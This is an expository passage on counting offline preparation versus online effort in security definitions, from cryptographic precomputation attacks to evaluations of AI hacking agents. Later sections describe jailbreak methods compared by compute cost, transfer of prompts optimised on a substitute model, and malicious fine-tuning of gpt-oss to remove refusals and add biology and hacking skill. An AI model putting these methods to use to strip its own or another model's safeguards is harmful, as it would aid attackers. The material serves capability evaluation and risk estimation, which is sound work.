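One defence of the standard definition is that attackers share preparation among many targets, so its cost per target is negligible. Bernstein and Lange call this a fallacy. Suppose an attacker prepares for P-256 and then attacks $2^{40}$ keys, or about a trillion, at a cost of $2^{85}$ each. Each target's share of the preparation is

$$\frac{2^{170}}{2^{40}} = 2^{130}$$

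This is four times the work needed to break each key separately without preparation. The shared preparation would take more work than the online phase unless there were about $2^{85}$ targets.

An attacker with a trillion targets can do better by reusing the walks from breaking one key against the next. Bernstein and Lange cite earlier work showing that this divides the computation per key by the square root of the number of keys. For $2^{40}$ keys, it falls from $2^{128}$ to about $2^{108}$ steps per key, without the $2^{170}$ steps of preparation. The best preparation for a single target, when preparation isn't counted, can therefore be very different from what an attacker with many targets and limited resources would choose.

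Sharing preparation across targets looks more favourable for AES. Spread over $2^{42}$ keys, the $2^{128}$ steps of preparation come to $2^{86}$ per key, about the same as the online work. But an attacker could reduce the work per key just as much without tables by trying each possible key once against all the targets, much as Openwall suggests for unsalted hashes. In both cases, someone still has to be able to do the total work, as was possible for the 512-bit primes that Adrian and colleagues attacked. An evaluator who wants to ignore preparation therefore has to check both the number of targets and the total work.

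### Measuring the cost of an attack differently

Bernstein and Lange examine four ways to repair the definition. Two still exclude preparation but change how the resources needed to run the attack are measured, in the hope that large tables will count as a substantial use of resources.

Under the standard definition, a program can read any entry of a table in one step, however large the table is. A possible alternative is to count the logic gates in a circuit that carries out the attack, but this leaves the total for these attacks at about $2^{86}$. Looking up a single entry in a large table takes many gates, because the circuit needs gates connected to the whole table. But these attacks make their look-ups in large batches, and a circuit can handle a large batch together by sorting the look-ups, which takes little more than the number of gates needed to read the table once.

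The other measure multiplies the area of a chip by the time it runs. Stored data takes up area for the whole attack, and signals need time to cross a large chip. One of the AES tables needs an area of about $2^{43}$ for about $2^{43}$ steps, a product of about $2^{86}$, and covers about $2^{86}$ keys. If the attacker filled the same area with small key-testing circuits, the chip could test about as many keys in the same time. The table therefore has no advantage over trying keys one by one, and the product for the whole attack is again about $2^{128}$.

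| | AES-128 | P-256 |
|---|---|---|
| Usual attack, without preparation | $2^{128}$ | $2^{128}$ |
| Prepared attack, running time plus program length | $2^{86}$ | $2^{86}$ |
| Prepared attack, number of gates | $2^{86}$ | $2^{86}$ |
| Prepared attack, chip area times running time | $2^{128}$ | $2^{128}$ |
| Preparation, which all three measures leave out | $2^{128}$ | $2^{170}$ |

Sorting records cited by Bernstein and Lange provide some physical evidence for the chip measure. Computers sorted 43,700 items per joule of energy in a list of ten billion, but only 9,700 per joule in a list of a trillion, so efficiency fell by a factor of 4.5. The chip measure predicts a factor of 10, while the usual formula for sorting predicts only 1.2 because it ignores data movement. Bernstein and Lange expect better chips to move the measured factor towards 10, since small lists should benefit more.

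The chip measure removes almost all of the benefit of preparation in these attacks, except for attacks on AES-128 with an advantage below about $2^{-32}$, such as the one with the 24-byte string. They say users arguably needn't worry about such small chances. The measure works only because the tables are very large. Many useful forms of preparation for an AI model, such as a rewritten prompt or a page of notes, take up almost no space, so a measure based on storage would barely count them.

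### Constructivity

The third repair puts a price on the search itself. The standard definition asks whether an attack exists, but Bernstein and Lange propose counting an attack only if a small program of limited cost could print it. If $B$ is the program that does the preparation and $A$ is the attack that it prints, the insecurity of $X$ becomes

$$\max_{\substack{\text{size}(B)\, \le\, u \\ \text{cost}(B)\, \le\, c}} \Pr\big[\,B \text{ prints an } A \text{ with } \text{cost}(A) \le t, \text{ and } A \text{ breaks } X\,\big]$$

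The size limit $u$ is necessary because $B$ could otherwise contain a finished copy of $A$ and print it. Printing takes few resources, so every attack that exists would again count.

The limit on computation, $c$, is necessary because a short program can require an enormous amount of it. The instructions for building the AES tables fit on a page, so a small $B$ can print the whole attack if it is allowed $2^{128}$ steps. A preparer could store some of the tables in $B$ to save work, but Bernstein and Lange know of no way to make $B$ much smaller than $A$ while keeping its computation well below $2^{128}$ steps.

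Attacks that someone could build still count. A chip that tries AES keys may contain billions of copies of the same circuit, and a small program can print that design with little computation. The chip needs $2^{128}$ units of area and time to break AES, so it doesn't make AES look weaker than it is.

The probability also has to include $B$'s random choices. Otherwise $B$ could print random bits, which would sometimes form a perfect attack by chance, and $B$ would get credit for its luckiest result.

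The cost limit $c$ in the definition of advice-assisted capability, $A(M, b \mid c, s)$, plays the same role as it does here. The size limit $s$ restricts what the attacker brings to the attempt, whereas $u$ restricts what the preparer knows at the start. An AI evaluation needs some version of both, and keeping test items from whoever prepares the advice serves the same purpose as $u$.

Choosing the size of $u$ is harder. Bernstein and Lange argue that people find real attacks, and that a person is a fairly small computer compared with code-breaking machines. They also acknowledge that many people working together have written gigabytes of software, so a tight limit could exclude things that humans really do. They reply, more speculatively, that a small program could simulate a world in which intelligent life evolves and finds the attack, though they admit that the simulation might be too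 slow.

The HAWK search raises the same difficulty in a more practical form, with Claude Mythos Preview as $B$ and the key-recovery program as $A$. A strict size limit would exclude the model because its weights are so large, even though it still had to discover the attack. Bernstein and Lange would allow a chain in which a small program prints a larger one that prints the attack, with a cost limit on each. For a language model, this chain would have to include its training and the human writing it learned from. An evaluator would then have to decide whether to count training that somebody else paid for as part of the attacker's cost.

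### Requiring one attack to work against many systems

The fourth repair is uniformity, which requires a single attack to work against a whole family of systems. An attack on RSA, for example, would have to accept keys of any length. A program filled with tables for one key length would then not count as an attack on the family.

Bernstein and Lange reject uniformity because people use particular systems. A definition that covers RSA keys of every length gives no security level for RSA-3072, and if someone fixes the length at 3072 bits to get one, the definition admits the prepared attacks again. One could instead define a family of $2^{128}$ ciphers resembling AES and require the attack to work on a random member, but researchers have little reason to study ciphers that nobody uses, so nobody could have much confidence in a conjecture about them. One can sensibly ask about a random elliptic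 curve over a random field, but the answer would not give the security of P-256.

They recommend combining constructivity with the chip measure. Uniformity and constructivity are easy to confuse because each can exclude stored tables. But an attack can be non-uniform and still easy to find, such as a program that works only on P-256 but takes an afternoon to write. It would count under constructivity but not under a strict uniformity requirement. Reporting only an AI model's uniform capability similarly leaves out specialised preparation that an attacker could easily do.

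### Collisions that nobody knows

Cryptographers already faced the gap between what exists and what people can find when they tried to define a secure hash function. A hash function turns a message of any length into a short string of fixed length, and two messages with the same hash form a collision. Collisions should be infeasible to find, but they must exist. If the output has $n$ bits, there are more messages of up to $n$ bits than possible outputs, so at least two must share a hash. There is therefore a very short program that prints those two messages.

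Rogaway (2006), in *Formalizing Human Ignorance*, points out that this makes the obvious definition of collision resistance useless. It would require that no efficient program print a collision, which is impossible for any hash function. When cryptographers say that a hash function resists collisions, they mean that nobody knows such a program. The traditional solution was to consider a large family of hash functions and require an attack to work on a randomly chosen member. This is a form of uniformity, and Rogaway objects that it does not describe real hash functions such as SHA-1, which NIST did not claim to have picked at random.

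Rogaway instead proposes leaving "secure" undefined and changing how theorems are stated. A theorem should give an explicit method for turning an attack on a protocol into collisions, rather than a claim that the attack implies that a collision-finding program exists.

Digital signatures are a simple example. Signing software usually hashes a message and signs only the hash. Suppose a forger, after seeing signatures on some messages, produces a valid signature on a new one. If the new message has the same hash as an earlier one, the forger has revealed a collision. If not, the forger has forged a signature on a new hash, which breaks the underlying signature scheme. Anyone who can forge signatures can therefore either find a collision or break the underlying scheme. As long as nobody knows how to do either, the signatures are safe, even though collisions exist.

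Bernstein and Lange find a gap in this approach. Rogaway's theorems require a method that is "explicitly given" in the proof, a phrase Rogaway doesn't define. An absurdly long proof could go through every possible pair of messages and, for each pair, give a program that prints it in case the two messages collide. At least one pair must collide, so the proof contains a program that prints a collision, even though nobody knows which program it is. Putting the method into the theorem itself avoids the problem, but it makes theorems harder to combine and excludes some standard proofs.

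Constructivity solves only part of the hash problem. For a hash function with an output of about a megabyte, any collision is so long that a small $B$ has no obvious way to print one. But a collision in SHA-512 would fit in about a thousand bits, so $B$ could contain it under any realistic size limit. Bernstein and Lange accept that a definition for SHA-512 remains an open problem. The 24-byte string for attacking AES also fits within the size limit, as does a flag from a hacking exercise. For such short advice, a definition needs to account for what the preparer knows, which a limit on program size does poorly.

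### Why many theorists keep the definition

Theorists call an attacker non-uniform if it receives advice without having to compute it, and many of them defend this model while accepting that it includes unrealistic attackers. Koblitz and Menezes (2019) report in *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* that Bellare wrote to one of them that definitions giving exact figures are non-uniform by nature, and was surprised that any reader would not know this. They also quote Coretti, Dodis, Guo and Steinberger, who report that theorists generally consider non-uniform attackers the right model, "despite being overly conservative".

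One reason to count attacks that nobody can find is that a designer doesn't know what attackers have already prepared. Aaronson, in *NSA in P/poly*, compares advance work on a shared Diffie-Hellman prime to the advice in P/poly. Before the Logjam study, a designer might have considered only attacks that begin when a connection opens. A proof that covers every possible advice string would have covered the prepared attack without anyone thinking of it. Bellare and Goldwasser argue more generally in their lecture notes that it is better to prove a system secure against a stronger attacker.

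The model also makes proofs easier to combine. Suppose a computer runs one protocol and then another. An attacker may begin the second with information from the first, and a theorem that already allows advice covers this case because that information can count as part of the advice. Advice also helps when a proof involves an attack that depends on random choices. If the attack succeeds 10% of the time on average, there must be some set of choices with which it succeeds at least 10% of the time, and whoever writes the proof can supply those choices as advice without explaining how to find them.

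*Another look at non-uniformity* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2013) argues that the non-uniform model, which gives attackers free advice, is unnatural and undesirable for proofs meant to guide practice. The usual theorem is that if a component is secure, a protocol built from it is secure. Allowing advice makes the conclusion stronger, but the theorem must then assume that the component resists attackers with advice. Researchers have spent decades testing components against attacks that people can find and much less time on attacks with free advice, so there is less evidence for that assumption.

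They found this mistake in a 2006 proof by Bellare about NMAC, a close relative of HMAC, which is a popular way to check that a message came from the right sender. Both use a hash function with a secret key. Bellare proved that NMAC's output looks random if the output of the hash function's core does, but the proof used a specially chosen pair of messages as advice. To work out a practical security level, Bellare then assumed that the best attack on the core was to guess its key. For messages of up to $2^{20}$ blocks, this gave security up to $2^{44}$ queries with MD5 and $2^{60}$ with SHA-1.

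An attacker with advice can use much better attacks on the core than guessing keys. For example, one of the possible inputs makes the fifth bit of the output 1 most often. An attacker who knows that input can ask for its output and look at that bit. Finding the input is infeasible, but so is finding the pair of messages that Bellare's proof relies on. When Koblitz and Menezes repeated the calculation with this kind of attack, the guarantee fell to at most $2^{22}$ queries for MD5 and $2^{30}$ for SHA-1, or about four million and one billion. The proof guarantees nothing beyond those numbers, but this does not mean that anyone can break NMAC with so few queries. Koblitz and Menezes also describe a signature scheme whose proof assumed security against attackers with advice, although its designers had chosen key sizes by considering only attacks without it.

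Referees for three major conferences wrote negative reports on Bernstein and Lange's paper before Asiacrypt published it in 2013. Bernstein and Lange posted the reviews online and complained of sloppy reviewing. Koblitz and Menezes accused the conference committees of suppressing alternative views.

The NMAC case shows one way to misuse the non-uniform model, but a theorist can still give every attacker free advice if the component's security estimate does the same. The resulting guarantees will be lower but correct. If the definition is changed instead, Bernstein and Lange expect most existing proofs to hold under constructivity, but they think that some will fail and that the chip measure will weaken many others. They suggest stating separately how an attack's chance of success changes and how its cost changes, so that researchers can replace a cost measure without redoing the whole proof.

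### Limits on what free preparation can achieve

Even unlimited preparation has a limited effect if the advice must be short. In 2018 Henry Corrigan-Gibbs and Dmitry Kogan proved this for discrete logarithms, the problem of finding $k$ from $P$ and $Q$. Their result covers generic methods, which combine and compare points without using any special property of how a computer represents them. If the curve has $N$ points, the advice has $S$ bits and the attack takes $T$ online steps, then the chance of success $\varepsilon$ satisfies

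$$\varepsilon \le \tilde{O}\!\left(\frac{S\,T^2}{N}\right)$$

The tilde means the formula ignores logarithmic factors. The formula has no term for preparation, so the limit holds however long an attacker has prepared.

For P-256, $N$ is about $2^{256}$. An attacker with $2^{50}$ bits of advice, or about 140 terabytes, needs roughly $2^{103}$ steps for a good chance of success, because $2^{50} \times (2^{103})^2 = 2^{256}$. That is far fewer than $2^{128}$ but still well out of reach. With $2^{86}$ bits, the attacker needs roughly $2^{85}$ steps, which is close to the number in Bernstein and Lange's attack. So no generic method can do much better than theirs with the same storage. A designer who wanted an attack to take $2^{128}$ steps even with $2^{128}$ bits of advice would need a curve with about $2^{384}$ points.

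This kind of theorem is the best argument for keeping non-uniform attackers in the theory. Requiring attacks to be constructive means estimating how much computation the preparer can do, and that estimate may be wrong or become outdated as computers improve. Corrigan-Gibbs and Kogan assume only a limit on the size of the advice.

However, their limit does not apply to the attack on Diffie-Hellman primes by Adrian and colleagues, which is not generic. The attack relies on splitting whole numbers into small prime factors, which cannot be done with points on a curve. Language models are even further from the generic setting, since the advice they receive is often text that they interpret using what they learned in training. No comparable theorem limits how much a page of notes can help a model, so evaluators have to measure the effect by experiment.

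## Measuring offline and online effort separately

Such an experiment needs one budget for work before an attack and another for the attack itself. Wei and colleagues use "adaptation-time compute" for computing that improves an agent before it encounters its target, and "deployment-time compute" for computing the agent uses on the target. These correspond to preparation and online effort, except that they leave out human work.

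### Five ways to improve the same agent

In the standard setup, the agent gets up to 20 rounds per attempt, and in each round it issues a command and reads the output. An attacker can use online computing for more attempts, for more rounds within each attempt, or for having the model study its latest failure and revise its instructions before trying again.

The remaining methods use practice exercises before the attack. In self-training, the researchers fine-tune the model on its own successful runs. In workflow refinement, the model redesigns its scaffold, and the researchers keep the best version. Wei and colleagues reviewed seven earlier evaluations, including some by OpenAI, Anthropic and the British and American government institutes. Five allowed repeated attempts and two varied the number of rounds, but none included prompt revision, self-training or workflow refinement.

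The compute budget was eight GPU-hours, meaning eight hours on one H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip. This total had to cover all 36 test exercises and any practice on the 54 development exercises.

| Method | When it uses computing | What eight GPU-hours allowed |
|---|---|---|
| More attempts | During the attack | Up to 33 attempts of 20 rounds |
| More rounds per attempt | During the attack | Up to 5 attempts of 50 rounds |
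| Revising the prompt after each failure | During the attack | Up to 15 attempts |
| Self-training | Before the attack | About 6 GPU-hours of preparation, then up to 3 attempts |
| Workflow refinement | Before the attack | About 2 GPU-hours per redesign, then up to 3 attempts |

Prompt revision did best, improving on the 58% baseline by more than 40% in relative terms, to above 81%. But the baseline agent had one attempt at each exercise and the prompt-revising agent had up to 15, so part of the gain came from trying again. Prompt revision still beat plain repetition with the same number of attempts, and each revision needed only one extra call to the model.

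Self-training used up three-quarters of the compute budget before the agent had tried a single test exercise. Collecting the practice runs took 1.7 GPU-hours, and fine-tuning took another 4.3. Workflow refinement also took a lot of compute, because the researchers had to test every redesign on the practice exercises, and the scores were so noisy that they struggled to tell which redesigns were better.

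If an attacker has only a few dollars' worth of computing and can retry freely, an evaluator who ignores preparation but allows plenty of retries will miss little. This weakens the case that evaluations must count preparation.

### Equal totals and equal online budgets

The result depends on counting offline and online computing toward the same budget. An attacker who prepares for a week before a one-hour attack still has the full hour. For that attacker, it is more useful to compare prepared and unprepared agents with the same online budget, as the definition of advice-assisted capability does. Self-training looks better on this comparison. After five passes through only 33 successful practice runs, the model consistently beat the original on unseen exercises, whether it had one attempt or several.

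How much preparation adds to the total effort also depends on the number of targets. Running the self-trained agent once on all 36 test exercises took 1.1 GPU-hours, compared with 6 GPU-hours of preparation. At the same rate, 3,600 similar targets would take about 112 GPU-hours, and the preparation would add only about 5% to that. As with Hellman's tables, an attacker can spread the preparation over enough similar targets that it adds little to the effort for each one.

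*Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) analyses how to divide a single computing budget between training and attempts, using a simplified mathematical model. If each of $N$ training examples costs $c_N$ and each of $k$ attempts costs $c_k$, the budget is

$$C = N c_N + k c_k$$

The best split of a budget between training and attempts is roughly where a little more of either would help equally. A larger share than this rule suggests should go to training while it still makes each extra attempt more productive. This is some reason to expect the balance in Wei and colleagues' experiment to change with a larger budget, but they didn't test one large enough to find out.

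Self-training also has a drawback that a one-attempt score can't show. When Wei and colleagues trained the model for ten passes instead of five, it did better on first attempts at the practice exercises, but its answers became less varied and it scored lower when given many attempts.

A made-up example shows why variety across attempts matters. Suppose one model has a 30% chance of solving any exercise on each independent attempt. It solves 30% of exercises with one attempt and 97% with ten, since $1 - 0.7^{10} \approx 0.97$. A second model always solves the same half of the exercises and never solves the rest, so it scores 50% however many attempts it gets. The second model is more dangerous to a target that allows one attempt, but much less dangerous to a target that allows ten.

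The measured gain from self-training is somewhat uncertain because the test had only 36 exercises, each worth 2.8 percentage points. The confidence intervals account for differences between runs on the same exercises but not for the choice of exercises.

Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) show in *Phantom Gains* how easily repeated testing can produce a false improvement. They tested an unchanged model twice on competition mathematics, with 128 attempts at each problem. The model failed every attempt at 25 problems in the first test, but solved seven of them at least once in the second.

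They also compared self-training with training on a stronger model's answers, again in mathematics. The original model almost never solved 22 of the problems. Three kinds of self-training improved its results on at most two of these, while training on the stronger model's answers improved its results on between eight and eleven. If the same pattern holds for hacking exercises, self-training mainly makes a model more reliable at things it could already do occasionally, which would still be valuable to an attacker who gets only one attempt. Wei and colleagues excluded stronger models and other outside help, so their results are weak evidence about the larger gains such help might bring.

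### When a target allows only one attempt

Wei and colleagues call a target stateful if the attacker cannot undo the effects of earlier attempts, as with a login page that locks the account. A program file on the attacker's own computer is non-stateful, because the attacker can restore it and start again.

An attacker gets only one attempt on a stateful target, so they cannot repeat the attack or revise the prompt after a failure. They can allow more rounds within that attempt, but the agent cannot undo a bad step. Scores also levelled off at 40 rounds, after the agent had used 2.5 of the eight GPU-hours. Agents often got stuck repeating the same command, and long attempts could fill the model's context window, the amount of text it can handle at once. An attacker who had not prepared would have had no good use for the remaining 5.5 GPU-hours, which makes preparation more attractive here.

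One estimate of performance against stateful targets counted only first attempts on ordinary exercises. This accounts for the loss of retries, but a failed login on a real system might also alert a security team or change how the system responds to later steps in the same attempt.

Attackers who get only a few attempts at a target can sometimes make up for this by practising on a copy. Wei and colleagues assume that an attacker can study a target, reproduce its behaviour and practise on the reproduction. An agent might then fail 20 times on the copy and succeed on its first attempt at the real system. Those 20 failures count as preparation, although they would have been online effort if made against the real system. An evaluator who limits the number of attempts therefore also has to say whether the attacker could have copied the target.

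### Curves of success against cost

Some evaluators now report how success changes with the resources an attacker uses. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, did this for attempts to make models comply with harmful requests. They measured computation in FLOPs, or arithmetic operations. For each step of an attack, they counted the operations used by the target model, any helper model and the model that judged whether the attack had worked.

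Their risk-compute curves plot the share of requests for which an attack has succeeded against the average number of operations used so far. They summarise each curve with two numbers. The first is the computation at which an attack reaches 50% success. If $\hat{R}(\lambda)$ is the success rate within $\lambda$ steps and $\bar{C}(\lambda)$ is the average computation used by then, this is

$$C_{@0.5} = \min_{\lambda}\left\{\bar{C}(\lambda) : \hat{R}(\lambda) \ge 0.5\right\}$$

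The other number, average efficiency, is meant to measure an attacker's success per unit of computation. It is useful when no attack reaches 50%, since $C_{@0.5}$ is then infinite. For one model, two attacks levelled off at 31% and 42% success, and the more successful one was seven times as efficient. The published definition is slightly confusing because it divides the area under the curve by the total computation, which gives an average success rate, but Ehghaghi and colleagues report the results as success per trillion operations.

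The curves distinguish attacks that have the same success rate. Against one model without safety training, a gradient-based search and a method using ready-made prompt templates both succeeded on every request within ten steps. The search needed 59 trillion operations to reach 50% success, and the templates needed nine trillion. Moving from a model with half a billion parameters to one with seven billion increased the computation needed by a factor of 20 for the search, but by a factor of less than three for the templates. An evaluator who tested only the search would greatly overestimate how much protection the larger model had.

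The measured effort for the templates was low partly because other people had already designed them. Ehghaghi and colleagues counted the operations needed to use the templates, but not the work of inventing them. Their count is a fair estimate for an attacker who can download the templates, but it leaves out most of the effort for the first person to develop them, so an effort curve still depends on when the evaluator starts counting.

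Ehghaghi and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could do the computationally intensive search on a substitute model. They optimised prompts against Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open-weight model, and then used them on Qwen3-8B, which stood in for a closed model. The prompts succeeded on 15% of requests after ten steps. Success rose quickly at first and then levelled off, so searching longer on the substitute did not raise the success rate to 50%. They conclude that a substitute can reduce computation to a fraction of the original amount, though in this case the success rate was also much lower.

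The framework adds all of an attack's computation together, but a defender would want to see the work on the substitute model separately, since the closed model's provider cannot observe or limit that work.

### How much success a larger online budget buys

Recent tests of hacking agents have varied the online budget much more than the preparation. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), Kassianik, Nelson and Singer ran current models on 39 exercises from *Cybench*. They gave most models up to $2.10 per attempt, then checked which of the recorded runs would have succeeded within $0.80.

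Claude Opus 4.8 solved 55.6% within the lower limit and 74.4% with the full budget, while GPT-5.5 rose from 91.5% to 94.0%, so the gap between them narrowed from 36 points to 20. For DeepSeek v4 Flash, raising the limit increased spending by 61% and the number of successes by 14%. For this reason, *CT0* (2026), which describes a model trained for cybersecurity, argues that an agent's score is meaningful only when the evaluator discloses the budget.

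Even tests with generous token budgets may stop too early. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports UK AI Security Institute results on 71 capture-the-flag exercises, with up to 50 million tokens (short pieces of text) allowed per attempt. All ten models were still improving at that limit. On a simulated network attack with 32 steps, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. The researchers used a simple general-purpose scaffold, so the results approximate uniform capability as the online budget grows. A carefully prepared agent might do better at every budget.

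An evaluator also has to decide how to divide the online budget. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten shorter runs with the same total number of tokens on *TerminalBench*, a test of command-line tasks. The shorter runs did better on average only when the total was somewhere above five million tokens. With less, each run ended before the model could get far enough. Newer models generally gained less from splitting the budget, and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse than it did in one long run.

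McFadyen and colleagues also use "stateful" differently from Wei and colleagues. They call a test stateful if the environment keeps its state between commands. Most capture-the-flag exercises are stateful in this sense, even if the tester can reset them completely between attempts.

They recommend reporting a curve whose high end represents well-resourced attackers and whose low end represents poorly resourced ones. But an attacker with little money for the attack itself may still have downloaded a model that somebody else prepared. A curve measured with an unprepared agent would then give the wrong estimate of what that attacker can do.

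### Varying both budgets

*CyberFactory* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) varied both preparation and online time on more recent models. It used *CyberGym*, a test that gives an agent the code of a real program and a description of a known flaw. The agent has to produce an input that crashes the old version but not the repaired one.

With one hour per task, the open-weight model Qwen 3.5 solved 29.6% of tasks. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned it on successful runs by other agents, which raised this to 58.1% with the same time and scaffold. This shows a large benefit from preparation at a fixed online budget. The preparation was much larger than in Wei and colleagues' experiment, since the training used 256 GPUs, which would use up that experiment's eight GPU-hours in less than two minutes.

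Yang and colleagues also wrote a reusable file of instructions for analysing vulnerabilities. It describes a general procedure that the model can follow on any task in the test, and it contains no solutions. They gave it to another open-weight model, GLM 5.2, and reduced the time limit from 60 minutes to 15. The success rate rose slightly:

| GLM 5.2 | 15 minutes | 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Without the instructions | Not reported | 43.3% |
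| With the instructions | 46.5% | Not reported |

The score with instructions is the average of five separate runs per task, not the best of five. The score without instructions comes from only one run per task, so the 3.2-point difference could partly be chance.

If extra time never hurts, the unaided model would have scored at most 43.3% in 15 minutes, and the model with instructions would have scored at least 46.5% in 60 minutes. Ignoring chance variation, the instructions therefore helped by at least 3.2 percentage points at both time limits. But without measured scores for these two empty cells, we can't tell whether the instructions mostly saved time or also let the model solve tasks it could not otherwise solve. An attacker with plenty of time would gain little from instructions that only saved time, but more time would not replace instructions that extended what the model could do.

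GLM 5.2 used the recommended methods of exploring possible inputs in about 4% of runs without the instructions and in almost all runs with them, so the instructions may mostly have led the model to use methods it already knew.

A complete table would also help to predict which defences work. Here are some invented success rates for two models:

| | One attempt | Ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, unprepared | 20% | 60% |
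| Model A, prepared | 25% | 65% |
| Model B, unprepared | 20% | 25% |
| Model B, prepared | 60% | 65% |

An evaluator who tested only without preparation and with one attempt would measure a 20% success rate for both models. Testing only with preparation and ten attempts would give 65% for both. But if defenders locked an account after one failure, prepared attackers would succeed 25% of the time with model A and 60% with model B. If defenders changed their systems often enough to make old preparation useless, attackers with ten attempts would succeed 60% of the time with model A and 25% with model B.

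A study with one fixed total budget, like Wei and colleagues', covers only a diagonal line through such a table, because each extra hour of preparation leaves one less hour for the attack. Evaluators can fill in the rest without running a new test for every cell, since cutting off the same recorded runs at different points gives results for many online budgets, as Kassianik and colleagues did. Preparation is harder to vary because each level may require another round of training or a redesigned scaffold.

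### Counting all the costs of preparation

Evaluators also need to count preparation that fails. *Agent Plasticity* (2026), which measures how agents improve through experience without changing their weights, includes the resources spent on updates that the system rejects. It then tests the improved agents on separate games whose results they could not learn from. If an attacker tries ten redesigns and keeps one, counting only the successful redesign would understate the effort that went into preparation.

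Experiments outside security show that preparation can quickly save more than it costs, but it doesn't always. *Exo* (2026) describes an agent that modifies its own tools as it works. On a series of everyday computer tasks, learning made the agent more expensive at first, but by the ninth task its total cost was lower than the comparison agent's.

*JustRUA* (2026) reports less encouraging results for agents controlling robots. Expert demonstrations and a library of skills that the agent wrote itself changed its behaviour, but neither clearly improved on the standard setup. Both also made every later run more expensive because the model had to read the extra material. The agents practised each task only once, so more practice might have helped. The formulas for cost per success assumed that preparation doesn't change the cost of an attempt, but a long set of notes can raise it.

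Some useful preparation needs almost no computing. Kassianik and colleagues first tested GPT-5.6 Sol through an ordinary account, and it solved 9.4% of the *Cybench* exercises because it refused in 106 of 117 runs. After their account passed an OpenAI identity check, the same model solved 87.2%. They warn that other changes to the service between the two tests may have contributed. A table that recorded preparation only in GPU-hours would list both results under no preparation.

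## Fine-tuning a model for the task beforehand

Someone who has downloaded a model can retrain it without passing an identity check. They can train it until it stops refusing requests, and they can also try to teach it skills it lacked. In both cases, they have the altered weights ready before the attack begins. The retrained model usually costs no more to run than the original.

OpenAI's products show both effects. A version of GPT-5.6 trained for security work completed 95% of requests for help with sensitive tasks, such as getting past a login system, compared with 1.5% for the standard version, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers' requests far less often* (2026). Most of that gap comes from the trained version's greater willingness to help. The later GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI trained from GPT-6 Astra, seems to have gained skill as well. It did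 better than Astra on most security tasks, including ones that Astra didn't refuse, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026).

OpenAI offers these versions only to vetted customers. An attacker with an open-weight model would have to do similar training themselves, and in 2025 OpenAI tried to estimate how capable that would make the model.

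### Making gpt-oss as dangerous as possible

Before OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained the larger of its two versions to be as capable as they could in biology and hacking. They called this malicious fine-tuning and reported the results in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. Developers of earlier open-weight models had mostly reported how often the released version refused harmful requests, which is weak evidence about a retrained version.

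They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect data on the harmful task, and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. This attacker could not have built a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could train it much further. To simulate this attacker, they used OpenAI's most effective internal methods for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training makes higher-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

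One kind of training rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it did about as well as before on general science questions.

The other kind was meant to add skill. For biology, the team used public and private question sets to train the model to browse the web while it reasoned. They also had o3, then one of OpenAI's best models, insert mistakes into laboratory protocols, and trained gpt-oss to find them. They note that a novice probably could not have assembled some of this material. For hacking, they used 264 capture-the-flag exercises at high-school, college and unclassified difficulty levels. They used *Cybench* to decide when to stop training and kept a set of professional-level exercises for the final test. The model could again browse the web, except for sites with published solutions.

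Biology scores rose substantially on many tests. On one set of long written questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, and the retrained model scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%. Removing refusals and adding the browser account for most of the improvement. The retrained model still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in protocols, even though the team had made training data for that task.

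The retrained model scored one point better than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and worse on the other three. The two models were about equal on average across four more tests, which were run with help from SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High", the level at which its rules call for stronger safeguards.

Wallace and colleagues ran two further experiments to see whether an attacker could easily get more out of the model. Taking the most common answer from several copies of the model did not help. They also checked whether OpenAI had weakened the model by cutting several biology datasets to about half their size before its original training. The model did no worse than o4-mini, which has similar general ability and whose training data OpenAI had not cut in this way. They suggest that an attacker might therefore gain little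 by restoring the missing data, although they also list doing so as something that could have raised their scores further.

### Why the hacking scores barely moved

Training on hacking raised the score on the professional exercises by less than the margin of error. The team also tested the models on five simulated networks, where an agent has to chain several steps together, and every model scored zero unless it received hints.

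Training against refusals could not help, because gpt-oss had never refused these exercises. The browser also helped little. Even after training, the model did not browse in 74% of runs, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4%. Most failures came from habits such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up on promising approaches, and had little to do with security knowledge. OpenAI had already trained the model extensively for general agent work, so a few hundred more exercises did not fix these habits.

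The team also tried training on successful runs by a precursor of o3, and having the model propose several next steps and pick the best. Neither raised scores by more than four percentage points.

That left repeated attempts. Wallace and colleagues fitted a curve to the model's results and estimated that it would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75% of the professional set. Their formula allows for the fact that a model tends to repeat its mistakes:

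$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^{k^{\beta}}$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success on one attempt. If $\beta$ is 1, the attempts are independent. If $\beta$ is smaller, $k$ attempts are equivalent to only $k^{\beta}$ independent ones. If $p$ is 0.2, for example, an attacker would need seven independent attempts for a 75% chance of at least one success, but 39 attempts if $\beta$ were 0.5. The figure of 367 is a rough estimate because it comes from extending the fitted curve.

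Wallace and colleagues think that a well-resourced attacker might manage hundreds of attempts when searching open-source code on their own computers, but that needing that many would probably deter someone trying to stay hidden on a live system.

Fine-tuning can substantially improve a model's hacking in some cases. Yang and colleagues later nearly doubled Qwen 3.5's score on *CyberGym* by training it on other agents' successful runs. Wallace and colleagues had tried the same kind of training without success, so the method alone doesn't explain the difference. The two groups used different models, amounts of data and tests, and nobody has separated the effects of these differences.

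### Comparing a prepared model with unprepared rivals

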